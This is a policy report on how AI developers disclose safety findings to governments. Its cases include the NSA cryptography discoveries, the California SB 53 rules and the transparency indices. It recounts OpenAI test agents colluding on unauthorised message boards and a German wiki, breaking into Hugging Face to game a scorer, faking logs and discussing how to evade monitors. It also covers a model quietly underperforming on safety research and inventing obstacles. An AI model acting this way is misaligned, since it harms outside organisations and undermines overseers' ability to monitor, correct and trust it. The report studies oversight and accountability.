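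The only outside confirmation has come from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA briefed. Its chief technical officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told the Financial Times that the discovery was "new" and "valid", though it posed no immediate threat.

The case shows that developers will volunteer an important finding, but this one was unusually easy to share. The weaknesses are in mathematics that neither company invented, so the report exposed no failure of theirs. The report also showed how capable their models are. In the earlier model, R was close to zero or even negative. The case is therefore weak evidence that developers would be as forthcoming about a safeguard that failed.

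### The request to pause

In early December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their statement.

The NSA had a plausible reason to ask. Each new attack method is another secret someone could steal from a company's computers, and organisations that can barely replace one set of codes would struggle to replace a second.

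In a Fortune article, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser argued against slowing down research. She wants researchers to disclose their findings carefully but to keep looking, because nobody can assume that a discovery will stay inside one country or a few companies. OpenAI and Anthropic cited the article in their statement and added that other countries have laboratories too.

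Their own experience supports this. Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, so a third probably could too. (It's unclear from the statement whether they found the same ones.) A pause would also stop researchers from testing the replacement codes that people are now being told to depend on.

Goldwasser's argument is strong against a general pause. It is weaker against the request for a small team, which would let some research continue. But the team would coordinate with the NSA, which also breaks foreign codes and could steer the team towards the work most useful to the agency. The Vulnerabilities Equities Process is supposed to balance spying against security in decisions about software flaws, but the companies don't mention in their statement whether the government used it here.

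### How much could the public safely know?

An invented example shows how long secrecy about a weakness might be useful. Suppose 10,000 organisations use an affected code, a fifth of those still using it switch each year, and a hostile laboratory has a 5% chance each month of finding the same weakness. After a year, there is a 46% chance that the laboratory has found it, and 8,000 organisations are still exposed. Keeping the method secret has given them valuable time but has not made them safe. They also need a clear public warning, because they won't pay for an expensive change without knowing why it is urgent.

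Switching doesn't protect messages that have already been copied, either. The NSA says foreign adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later. Publishing the method could therefore remain harmful long after most people have switched, which makes the case for lasting secrecy stronger than it is for an ordinary software flaw.

The argument doesn't apply equally to everything the companies withheld.

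| Information | Value to an attacker | Value to everyone else | Published by 6 December? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaknesses exist | Some: a search is likely to succeed | A reason to switch | Yes |
| Which codes they affect | Some: where to search | Which systems to replace first | No |
| How the attacks work | Very high | Experts could check the claims | No |
| When the companies found and reported them | Low | Whether they reported promptly | No |

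The hardest item is the list of affected codes. Naming them would shorten an attacker's search, but operators of old equipment often can't replace everything at once and need to know where to start. Investors are also guessing, because the statement doesn't say whether the weaknesses affect Bitcoin, whose signatures depend on a kind of mathematics called elliptic curves. Bitcoin's price rose from about $43,300 to almost $44,700 on the day of the statement, then fell back by mid-afternoon.

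Secrecy about the method also prevents most outside experts from checking the claims. On 30 November, Anthropic published four papers about lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the newer codes. One describes a new attack. A panel of outside cryptographers could read the papers, and soon concluded that the attack does not break the current American standards. Only a few companies and agencies can examine the weaknesses in the older codes, so the public has to trust people who have already described the threat in two different ways. Secrecy is still justified while so many systems depend on the older codes.

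The case for hiding the dates is much weaker. Exact dates might help a rival judge how quickly the companies' models are improving, but the months in which each company found its weakness and told the government would be enough to show whether "promptly" meant days or half a year. If even the months are too sensitive to publish, the companies could give the dates to a congressional committee or an inspector general, who could check them against the government's records.

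## Did OpenAI have to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face?

OpenAI probably did not have to report the attack, at least as California's officials read the law. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Because the attack made OpenAI look careless, it is a better test of whether governments hear about a developer's failures than the later discoveries about cryptography, which made OpenAI look capable.

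### Who knew what, and when

The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, and OpenAI had turned off some of their usual safeguards. Each agent was supposed to work alone, without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them instead exchanged messages on an unauthorised board. About 700 of those then joined the attack. They took credentials, copied some private data and gained deep access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers.

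The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how to fool an automated scorer. Many of their tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way, and they soon found a trick for producing the answers anyway. They believed the scorer would check how they had got the answers, but it only checked the answers themselves.

Most of the dates in this table come from OpenAI's technical report on the attack.

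| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May | Agents in training leave each other messages on an internal service. Others start using a German wiki | An OpenAI team sees some of the internal activity late in the month |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' message board | On-call staff, who advise that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | OpenAI investigates an outage that the agents caused. Testing resumes two days later | Security leaders, who don't realise that the agents are communicating |
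| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face, which shuts them out | Hugging Face, but not OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack | The public and law enforcement, but not whose model it was |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its data is affected | OpenAI still doesn't know its agents are responsible |
| 19–20 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to its own agents | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
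| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility | Everyone |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish reports | Everyone |
| 4 September | Reuters reports on the German wiki | Everyone |

OpenAI's staff saw warning signs at least three times before the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that weaknesses in how the company escalated them contributed to the incident. California's 15-day reporting period starts when a developer discovers an incident, so it will start late at a company whose teams don't pass on warnings.

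The public first learned of the attack from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew which model was behind it. OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July, told Hugging Face that day, and told the public the next day. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had also been in contact with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

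OpenAI could hardly have kept the attack secret for long, because Hugging Face's investigation had already found the name of an OpenAI server. In the earlier model of when developers benefit from reporting, the chance of exposure, q, was close to 1.

### Was it a critical safety incident?

Three of the four kinds of incident in SB 53 require death, injury or catastrophic damage, and the attack caused none of these. Only the fourth, in which a model deceives its developer, could apply. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written for the Institute for Law & AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) compared the attack with each part of that definition and concluded that it was unclear whether the law applied.

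One condition is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide anything. A month later, Wijk and colleagues reported that at least a fifth of the agents they studied showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7% had faked some entries, although the fakes the investigators found were small and obvious tests. Agents also often reasoned about how to evade automated security checks, including OpenAI's.

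It would be a weak defence for OpenAI to say that the agents wanted to fool a scorer and rarely thought about deceiving people. The agents saw the scorer as OpenAI's check on whether they had cheated, so fooling it meant deceiving OpenAI, even if no person reviewed their work.

A better defence is that the deception has to be the means of getting around the controls. The agents mostly broke through OpenAI's controls without deceiving anyone. OpenAI also wasn't monitoring the agents' reasoning during this test, so there was less monitoring to subvert.

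The deception must also happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. This exclusion is narrower than KQED's description, which was that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. The test measured whether agents could attack the software they were given, and its instructions were to use one particular flaw. It wasn't designed to elicit faked records or an attack on another company. Arnold and Llerena think the attack arguably meets this part of the definition.

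Finally, the behaviour must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest requirement to meet. Most improvements in a model's abilities make a catastrophe somewhat easier to cause. An attack that injured nobody and cost little also falls far short of what the act calls a catastrophe.

However, the test in the act is what the behaviour demonstrates about risk, not how much harm it did. The act lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight as one of the routes to catastrophe. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and wrote that today's models present the possibility of losing control. Those statements would make it awkward for the company to argue later that the attack had revealed no material increase in risk.

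OpenAI could still point out that the main model was a research prototype it never meant to release, and that it has since restricted access to the model. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software around its public products could make an agent more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test.

A report is due only if the incident meets every part of the definition, so doubt about catastrophic risk is enough to make the state's position reasonable. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, told the 10 August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Wijk and colleagues published their evidence of faked records 16 days later. The office may have had private information, but the public evidence of deception became considerably stronger after the hearing.

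Arnold and Llerena object that a developer must report to the state only after it knows whether its model was deceptive and what that implies about the risk of catastrophe, although reports are meant to help people find this out. Their objection fits this case well. In its July statement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to get the test's solutions. Only the August investigation showed that most of their effort had gone into fooling the scorer, which is much better evidence of deception.

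### What a report would have contained

If the law had applied, OpenAI would have had to report the incident by 4 August, 15 days after it connected its agents to the attack. The report would have had to include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualified, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. OpenAI's public statement of 21 July already covered most of this.

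Outsiders wanted to know much more. The table compares what a report must contain with some of the questions that Arnold and Llerena collected in July.

| Question | Would a report have had to answer it? | What the public knew by mid-September |
|---|---|---|
| What were the agents told to do? | No | A summary of the instructions |
| How did their safeguards differ from those of public models? | No | Several were off or missing |
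| How long did OpenAI take to notice? | No | The alert that exposed the attack came eight days after the first break-in |
| Had anything similar happened before? | No | Yes, from May onwards |
| Was the test environment secure enough? | No | OpenAI's own assessment |
| When would testing restart, and with what safeguards? | No | Some work was resuming under new controls |

OpenAI voluntarily answered several of these questions in its 37-page technical report. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the report left out the exact prompt and contained no code. Hugging Face had published a slightly shorter but more technical account four weeks earlier.

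A confidential report could have included everything in the table, since the act doesn't stop developers from volunteering more than it requires. But the state couldn't have cited the required contents to demand all of it. An official who read a report with only the required contents would have learned less than someone who read OpenAI's website.

### What the outside investigators agreed not to examine

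OpenAI let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, study how the agents had behaved. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, spoke with nine researchers, and received about 1,300 unredacted records of agents' actions and reasoning. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 worth of free use of its model for the analysis.

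Wijk and colleagues set out the limits they accepted:

- OpenAI chose the period, the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from the last week of it.
- They did not examine the earlier incidents during training, or the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.
- They left out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and the quality of OpenAI's investigation and planned repairs.
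- They did not ask whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern of incidents, or how training had produced the behaviour.
- OpenAI could remove any non-public information from most of their report, though not their description of the main terms.

The investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. But the records were far too long for them to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. This was one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

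Their report is still good evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. It includes embarrassing findings, which suggests that OpenAI didn't use its power to remove information simply to protect its image. But it provides almost no evidence about whether OpenAI's managers should have acted sooner. The period it covers began a month after an internal team had noticed the agents' messages, and it could not cover the company's response. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a policy group, told Mission Local that it was still unclear what OpenAI knew and when.

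These limits don't show that OpenAI was hiding something. The dates have an innocent explanation, since agents took control of an internal service on 26 June and Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. OpenAI also volunteered some of the most awkward facts, including the advice on 27 June that the test didn't need to stop. But outsiders have had to rely on OpenAI's own account for most of this history.

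*OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, who thinks the problem goes beyond this case. Groups such as METR need companies to keep giving them access, so they have to weigh how hard to press them. A government investigator with a legal right to the records would not face that tradeoff.

### The German website

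The investigators had agreed not to look for a wider pattern, but other researchers soon found evidence of one. On 4 September, Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters that agents had taken over a German wiki for programmers (*OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*). Starting in May, the agents made more than 15,000 edits, sharing ways to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide their behaviour. When a moderator began deleting the pages in June, the agents created backups.

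Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the wiki for weeks and kept it quiet. Four people said that some investigators had wanted a wider inquiry but met resistance from colleagues, including legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. The company hasn't said when it learned about the wiki, so outsiders can't check the anonymous sources' timeline.

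OpenAI has given two main reasons for not disclosing the incident. Before the story appeared, a spokesperson said the activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and so would not have belonged in a report on that attack. This is only partly convincing. OpenAI's technical report also describes the agents' attack on the company's own systems, which it says did not contribute to the Hugging Face break-in, to give "a more complete account". Those events at least involved the same internal service, so OpenAI had some basis for including them and leaving out the wiki. But that doesn't explain why OpenAI published nothing about the wiki elsewhere.

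Afterwards, according to Nolan, OpenAI said that the incident resembled others it had already disclosed, and that the industry had no standard for disclosing such events. The lack of a standard is a real problem. The similarity is a weaker defense, because outsiders can learn from a second case of agents secretly working together that the first was not a one-time event.

The wiki incident probably wasn't reportable in California either. The evidence of deception is arguably stronger than in the Hugging Face case, because agents shared tips for hiding from human monitors. But it would be hard to argue that edits to a largely dormant wiki demonstrated a higher risk of catastrophe.

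On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent European officials a report about the wiki, but would not say when. Officials may have known about the incident before Reuters made it public, or OpenAI may have reported it only afterwards, perhaps prompted by journalists. In the United States, Representative Pat Ryan said that after the Hugging Face attack he and a colleague had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer.

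OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack within a day, when exposure was almost certain, and confirmed the wiki incident only after reporters had found it. The model described earlier predicts this pattern, but two cases can't prove it. Hugging Face also urgently needed to know who had attacked it. KQED notes that on 20 July OpenAI had volunteered a separate case, in which an unreleased model escaped from a test and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

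Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that the researchers who found the wiki edits had identified more websites where agents, apparently OpenAI's, had acted without permission.

### Should the law cover more?

Soon after OpenAI's July statement, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their own models had broken out of tests, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Those models had also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and SB 53 did not cover these incidents either. Just before Meta's disclosure, KQED had warned that silence from Meta and several other developers didn't mean they had nothing to report. OpenAI's admission may have made it easier for Anthropic and Meta to come forward, or led them to search their own records.

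California's attorney general opened an investigation into the attack by OpenAI's agents. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive called for a law requiring AI companies to disclose such hacks. On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, the state's AI safety law. OpenAI had opposed the state's first attempt at such a law and supported SB 53 only after the governor signed it.

OpenAI wanted the law to cover models during training and testing. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. They would also have to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development.

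This definition fits the Hugging Face attack closely, but it would probably not cover the wiki incident, because anyone may edit the wiki and it held no obvious secrets. It would also not cover an attack that stayed inside the developer's own network. If Reuters' sources are right that OpenAI had known about the wiki incident for weeks by 4 September, it may already have known when it proposed the definition. That is at most weak evidence that OpenAI worded the definition to exclude the incident, because a company whose agents had just hacked another company would naturally address hacking first.

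Some people suspected a commercial motive. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he also thought the protections might be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California*). SB 53 already places its heaviest duties on large developers, so lawmakers could spare smaller companies by applying the new rules only to the large ones.

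A spokesperson for the emergency office defended the existing law, telling Mission Local that it was never meant to make AI companies report every security breach they are involved in. That is sensible when the company is an ordinary victim, for example when a criminal steals an employee's password, but it is a poor answer to the Hugging Face case, in which the company's own model was the attacker.

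Arnold and Llerena think the law should cover events that reveal unexpected behaviour, advanced abilities in areas such as hacking, or a security failure. They argue that California requires so little information in each report that it could require reports more often, and keep the narrow definitions for incidents that need a long report. Developers could include less urgent incidents in periodic reports, so that staff can deal with the problem before they write about it.

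## What do AI developers leave out?

Outsiders can't read a developer's confidential reports to a government. They learn of omissions when the company discloses the finding later, an employee talks, an investigator obtains the documents, or someone compares the company's public reports with its promises. Some omissions are much easier to discover than others. An attack on another organisation often becomes public because the victim also knows about it, as Hugging Face did in July 2026. If the omission is a test result that only three engineers saw, there is no victim who could disclose it. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how much companies withhold.

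Most of the available evidence also concerns what companies tell the public. They may tell governments much more, or withhold the same things from both.

### Why a finding may be missing

Developers sometimes leave out a result because they never ran the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (February 2026), the safety report on a new programming model, said that the company had no robust test of "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, and had relied on substitutes. Gaps are harder to interpret when the company doesn't explain them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticised xAI for including no data on AI research in its tests for dangerous capabilities. Outsiders can't tell whether xAI skipped those tests or withheld the results.

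A developer may also run a test and not report the result. There is no documented case of an AI developer hiding a completed dangerous-capability test from a government, but outsiders wouldn't know of one if companies had concealed the results well. In the case of the drug rofecoxib, outsiders learned which analysis Merck had left out of its report to the FDA only through court documents.

The German wiki is the clearest case of late disclosure, because the public learned about it from Reuters about four months after OpenAI's agents began editing it. OpenAI's report to European officials may have come sooner, but its date isn't public.

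Developers describe other findings only in general terms. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) checked what 13 developers publish. Eight list the kinds of safeguards they add to a model after training, but only three publish tests of how well their safeguards work. An official who reads that a model has "safeguards against cyber misuse" still doesn't know whether a criminal could get it to attack a water utility.

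Companies withhold some details that they think could cause harm if published. OpenAI's system card publicly summarizes a longer internal report on safeguards against hacking, but leaves out information that attackers might use. OpenAI and Anthropic likewise withheld the methods behind their cryptography findings.

Trade secrets are a common explanation for missing figures on training. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed how much computing power it used to train its model in its 2024 reporting, but not in 2025. Wan and colleagues suggest that developers in general see computing power as a competitive advantage, but this is an inference, and AI21 Labs may have had another reason. No developer has been confirmed to have withheld a safety finding on legal advice. The closest case is a Reuters report that legal advisers were among those at OpenAI who resisted a wider inquiry into its agents.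 OpenAI denied this.

Most AI companies don't publish how much computing power they use for training, which makes it hard to tell whether SB 53 applies to them, because the law covers only developers whose training runs are large enough. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI could identify only two frontier developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI as a large one. It was not clear from public information whether Anthropic or Google owed the state any reports.

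### When an omission is selective disclosure

An omission counts as selective disclosure only if the company knew about the finding and withheld it because of its likely effect on the reader.

| Why the finding is missing | Is it selective disclosure? | Evidence that would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ran the test | No, though the company may have feared the result | Plans for the test and reasons for dropping it |
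| The company kept the result to itself | Yes, if it feared the reader's reaction | Test records dated before the report |
| The report came late | Yes, if the company waited for a decision to pass | The date each manager learned of the finding |
| The report was vague | Yes, if staff removed a precise result to soften it | Earlier drafts |
| The details were dangerous | No, if the report still conveys how serious the finding is | Whether the agency could get the details securely |
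| The details were a trade secret or legally sensitive | Only if that reason was a pretext | Whether the company shared similar details when the news was good |

Danger and trade secrecy are much better reasons for withholding a finding from the public than from an agency that can keep secrets. A company that gives either reason for leaving a finding out of a confidential report implies that it expects a leak. That expectation may be reasonable, but the company could offer to show officials the finding on its own premises instead.

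Motive is difficult to prove from a single omission. Suppose a draft report to an agency lists 40 tests, and the final version leaves out the one on control software for water utilities. The draft proves that somebody knew about the result and removed it. But the security team might have removed it to send it separately to the people who could fix the software. An investigator would need a message giving the reason, or testimony from whoever made the change.

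A pattern in which results a developer reports can be more convincing evidence of selective reporting than a message. Suppose a developer ran 100 dangerous-capability tests in two years, and 80 had reassuring results. It reported 76 of those 80 (95%) but only five of the 20 worrying ones (25%). Any one of the missing results might have an innocent explanation, but the difference in rates would be hard to explain unless the results influenced what the developer reported. Turner and colleagues could make this comparison for antidepressants because the FDA had a list of the trials, but nobody outside an AI company has a list of its tests.

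### What the transparency indices measure

Wan and colleagues' index is a list of 100 yes-or-no questions about what a developer discloses. Seven companies prepared their own answers, and the researchers gathered public information on six others. Two researchers scored each answer separately and agreed 89% of the time. Each company could then dispute its score. Ten more companies, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple, declined to take part or didn't reply.

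The average score was 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, Anthropic 46, Google 41, Amazon 39 and OpenAI 35, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14.

| What the company discloses | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Tests of what the model can do | 12 |
| Measures to stop theft of the model's weights | 8 |
| Outside parties it hires to test for risks | 5 |
| Risk tests from before release, with results at release | 4 |
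| Tests of how well safeguards work | 3 |
| Risk tests that outsiders could repeat | 1 |
| How far test questions overlap with training data | 0 |

Wan and colleagues suggest that the likely reason for the gap between the first row and the fourth is that capability tests help to sell a model, while a published risk could be quoted in a lawsuit. This is plausible, but their scores don't measure developers' motives.

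The average had been 58 in 2024, but the two scores are hard to compare because only nine of the 100 questions stayed the same, many of the others became stricter, and the list of companies changed. The drop is therefore weak evidence that developers became much more secretive within a year, although a few companies, such as AI21 Labs, did stop publishing things they had published before.

IBM's score suggests that developers could disclose much more than they do. IBM published a cost of about $10 million for one of its models. Wan and colleagues conclude that companies' own choices explain more of the variation in disclosure than outside pressure does. But IBM may also have less to lose, because a rival would probably learn less of value from its small models than from the methods behind a frontier model.

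After seeing their draft scores, companies corrected or added to about 19 answers each on average, and scores rose by almost ten points. Some companies evidently leave things out because nobody has asked a precise question. An agency could get more information by sending a form with more precise questions, although this would work best for facts that the company doesn't mind sharing.

The Future of Life Institute's index relies more on judgement. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. Five of the companies also answered a survey. For information sharing, the experts gave Anthropic a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, and Meta a D+. Z.ai, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral got a D or D-.

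Those grades are fairly weak evidence about confidential reporting because they cover incident reports and notices to governments as well as matters such as whether a company publishes its model's standing instructions and what position it takes on AI safety laws. The institute also campaigns for stronger AI safety measures, so its priorities affect what it counts.

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no published system for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. It also found no promise from OpenAI, Meta or xAI to notify a government of dangerous capabilities. SB 53 has since created some duties, but in July the institute was still urging OpenAI to commit to telling authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold. It also wanted OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before staff use a model widely, rather than afterwards.

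Neither index can say how complete the summaries of internal use that developers send to California are, because those summaries are confidential.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published safety framework. An early test of that rule centred on the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. Days after the model's release in February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the rule (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

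OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a table listing dangerous capabilities, the harm each could cause, and the safeguards each requires. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity. At that level, the framework requires safeguards against misalignment (a model working against its developer's wishes) before "large-scale internal deployment". The list of safeguards includes no other condition, but in the column on harm, OpenAI explains that a model might get around the company's monitoring "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy.

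The Midas Project read the requirement as written. In the system card it published with the model, OpenAI had already called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also have long-range autonomy. After the complaint, OpenAI told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy.

The earlier text gives OpenAI's reading some support, since the phrase about autonomy was already there in April 2025. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary written when that version came out, said that High cyber capability "probably" called for the misalignment safeguards. So a careful reader with no stake in the dispute reached the Midas Project's interpretation, but was not certain of it.

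Another part of the framework counts against OpenAI's reading. A second table already calls for a report on misalignment safeguards when a model with long-range autonomy reaches High in any category, including biology. If the cybersecurity rule also applied only to autonomous models, it would add very little. A separate rule makes more sense if models that are good at hacking need these safeguards with or without autonomy. This isn't conclusive, since company documents are often repetitive, but the Midas Project has the better reading of the text.

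OpenAI and the Midas Project also disagreed about whether the model was autonomous. OpenAI relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for completing tasks unaided.

OpenAI treated its uncertainty about the model's cybersecurity and autonomy differently. It had no definitive evidence that the model was High in cybersecurity, but classed it as High because it couldn't rule that out. It also had no robust test of autonomy, but took the lack of evidence as a reason not to apply the safeguards. If it had been equally cautious about autonomy, the safeguards would have applied on either reading.

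Applying them would have been inconvenient for OpenAI, which was monitoring its staff's use of the model only after the fact. OpenAI concedes in the system card that this would not have been adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards. The company therefore had a reason to prefer the narrower reading, but that doesn't prove this was why it chose it.

OpenAI did better on disclosure than on compliance. It published the document that showed the missing test, the weak monitoring and the ambiguous wording. It could have avoided most of the trouble by changing the framework before the release, which SB 53 allows if the company publishes a justification. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the act requires so little.

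California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public ruling appears to have settled the question. By August OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Unfortunately, other companies may conclude from the dispute that they should publish less, because a shorter system card would have given the Midas Project much less to work with. A regulator that could read the full internal report wouldn't depend on what the company chose to publish.

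### Bad news that companies published anyway

The same system card includes much unflattering detail. Testers from the UK's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets around the safeguards on many kinds of requests. OpenAI's own testers found six complete universal jailbreaks in an earlier version of the system. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the automated monitor missed about one in nine of the model responses it should have caught, and roughly three in four of the responses it flagged were false alarms. SB 53 requires some public reporting when a company releases a model, but a company could comply with far less detail than this.

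OpenAI has also published failures that occurred during internal use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained to work on long tasks, which OpenAI gave to a limited number of staff. The model failed in new ways that tests before deployment had not caught, so OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests.

OpenAI made a more surprising admission in November 2026, in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Staff had noticed that GPT-6 Astra sometimes dropped working solutions or made up obstacles when asked to help with safety research. OpenAI then gave it matched programming tasks, described as safety research in one version and as research to make models more capable in the other. The model completed about 10% of the graded items in the first version and about 16% in the second. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol,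 showed almost no difference.

The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. The report is still bad news for OpenAI because its model was doing worse work without saying so, its monitors mostly missed this, and the company had not found the exact cause.

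The US state laws did not clearly require OpenAI to publish this, but it probably had several reasons to. No outsider had suffered harm and no manager had obviously broken a rule, so the downside of reporting, R, was fairly low. Publishing would let other developers check their own models for the same behaviour. Safety researchers generally want to publish, and a company that stops them may find it harder to keep them. Admitting failures also makes a company's reassuring results easier to believe.

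Reporting can also benefit a developer politically. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI asked California for a stricter law, and one expert told Fortune (2026) that this could help show regulators and investors that the company was advocating for safe development. A frank report on a failure might also help show this.

Some of these reasons apply mainly to problems that the company has already dealt with. They apply to the July account, since OpenAI had paused access and written new tests before publishing it. They apply less well to the November report, which is better evidence of candour because the cause was still unknown.

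These publications show that developers disclose some embarrassing findings, but not what share of bad findings they disclose. A company that publishes 10 worrying results in a year might have found 12 or 200.

### Employees who speak up

Staff are often the only people who know that a report is incomplete, and some who leave make their concerns public. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary.

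Robinson would have been well placed to know what the safety reports left out. But a regulator can't learn which test to ask about from a general criticism of a company's culture. Former employees may also have signed agreements that limit what they can say. The Future of Life Institute's July index criticises Meta for enforcing an agreement not to disparage the company.

SB 53 gives some protection to employees who go to the authorities. The Institute for Law & AI explains that any employee may report a violation of the act, such as a missing incident report, a misleading public statement or a failure to follow the company's framework. Only staff whose job is to manage the risk of critical safety incidents may also report a catastrophic risk when nobody has broken the law. It is unclear who belongs to this group, which might include everyone who works on information security or only part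 of the safety team.

The institute identifies several other limits:

- Contractors and outside evaluators get no protection under the act, although developers often hire contractors to attack and test their models.
- The act sets a high threshold for a catastrophic risk, whereas New York's whistleblower law covers a serious danger to a single person.
- The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating against an employee, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of the act.
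- An employee may use a company's anonymous internal channel in good faith, but needs "reasonable cause" for the concern to have a claim if the company finds out who it was and retaliates.

An employee can also sue over retaliation. The institute expects such a lawsuit to bring damages, but Tech Policy Press' *California’s new AI law misses the mark on whistleblower protections* criticises the lack of compensatory and punitive damages. It predicts long court arguments over what an employee can recover. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing who qualifies and weakening the safeguards.

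An engineer who wanted to tell the state about the water-utility finding would be in a weak position. The act's definition of catastrophic risk may leave out attacks that a criminal directs, so the engineer would have to argue that the model might attack without meaningful human oversight, or show that the company had broken its framework or misled the public.

The act protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists. If the people who told Reuters how long OpenAI had known about the German wiki were employees, the act probably didn't protect them.

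The internal channel may be more useful than it looks. A large developer must give the employee monthly updates on its response to the concern and brief its board every quarter. Even if the board does nothing, the briefings leave a dated record that the directors knew, which an investigator would need later.

### Investigators who can demand documents

Press reports can also prompt officials to investigate. On 4 August 2026 a group of state attorneys general, including Iowa's, wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). They complained that OpenAI never confirmed that its isolated test environment was in fact isolated. The letter cites a Reuters story, based on unnamed sources, about how long the company took to notice the attack. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* adds that the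 group thinks OpenAI may have broken consumer protection and data privacy laws.

In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began in the summer. CBS News reported that the FTC had asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the agency was also demanding testimony from Anthropic executives, and that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

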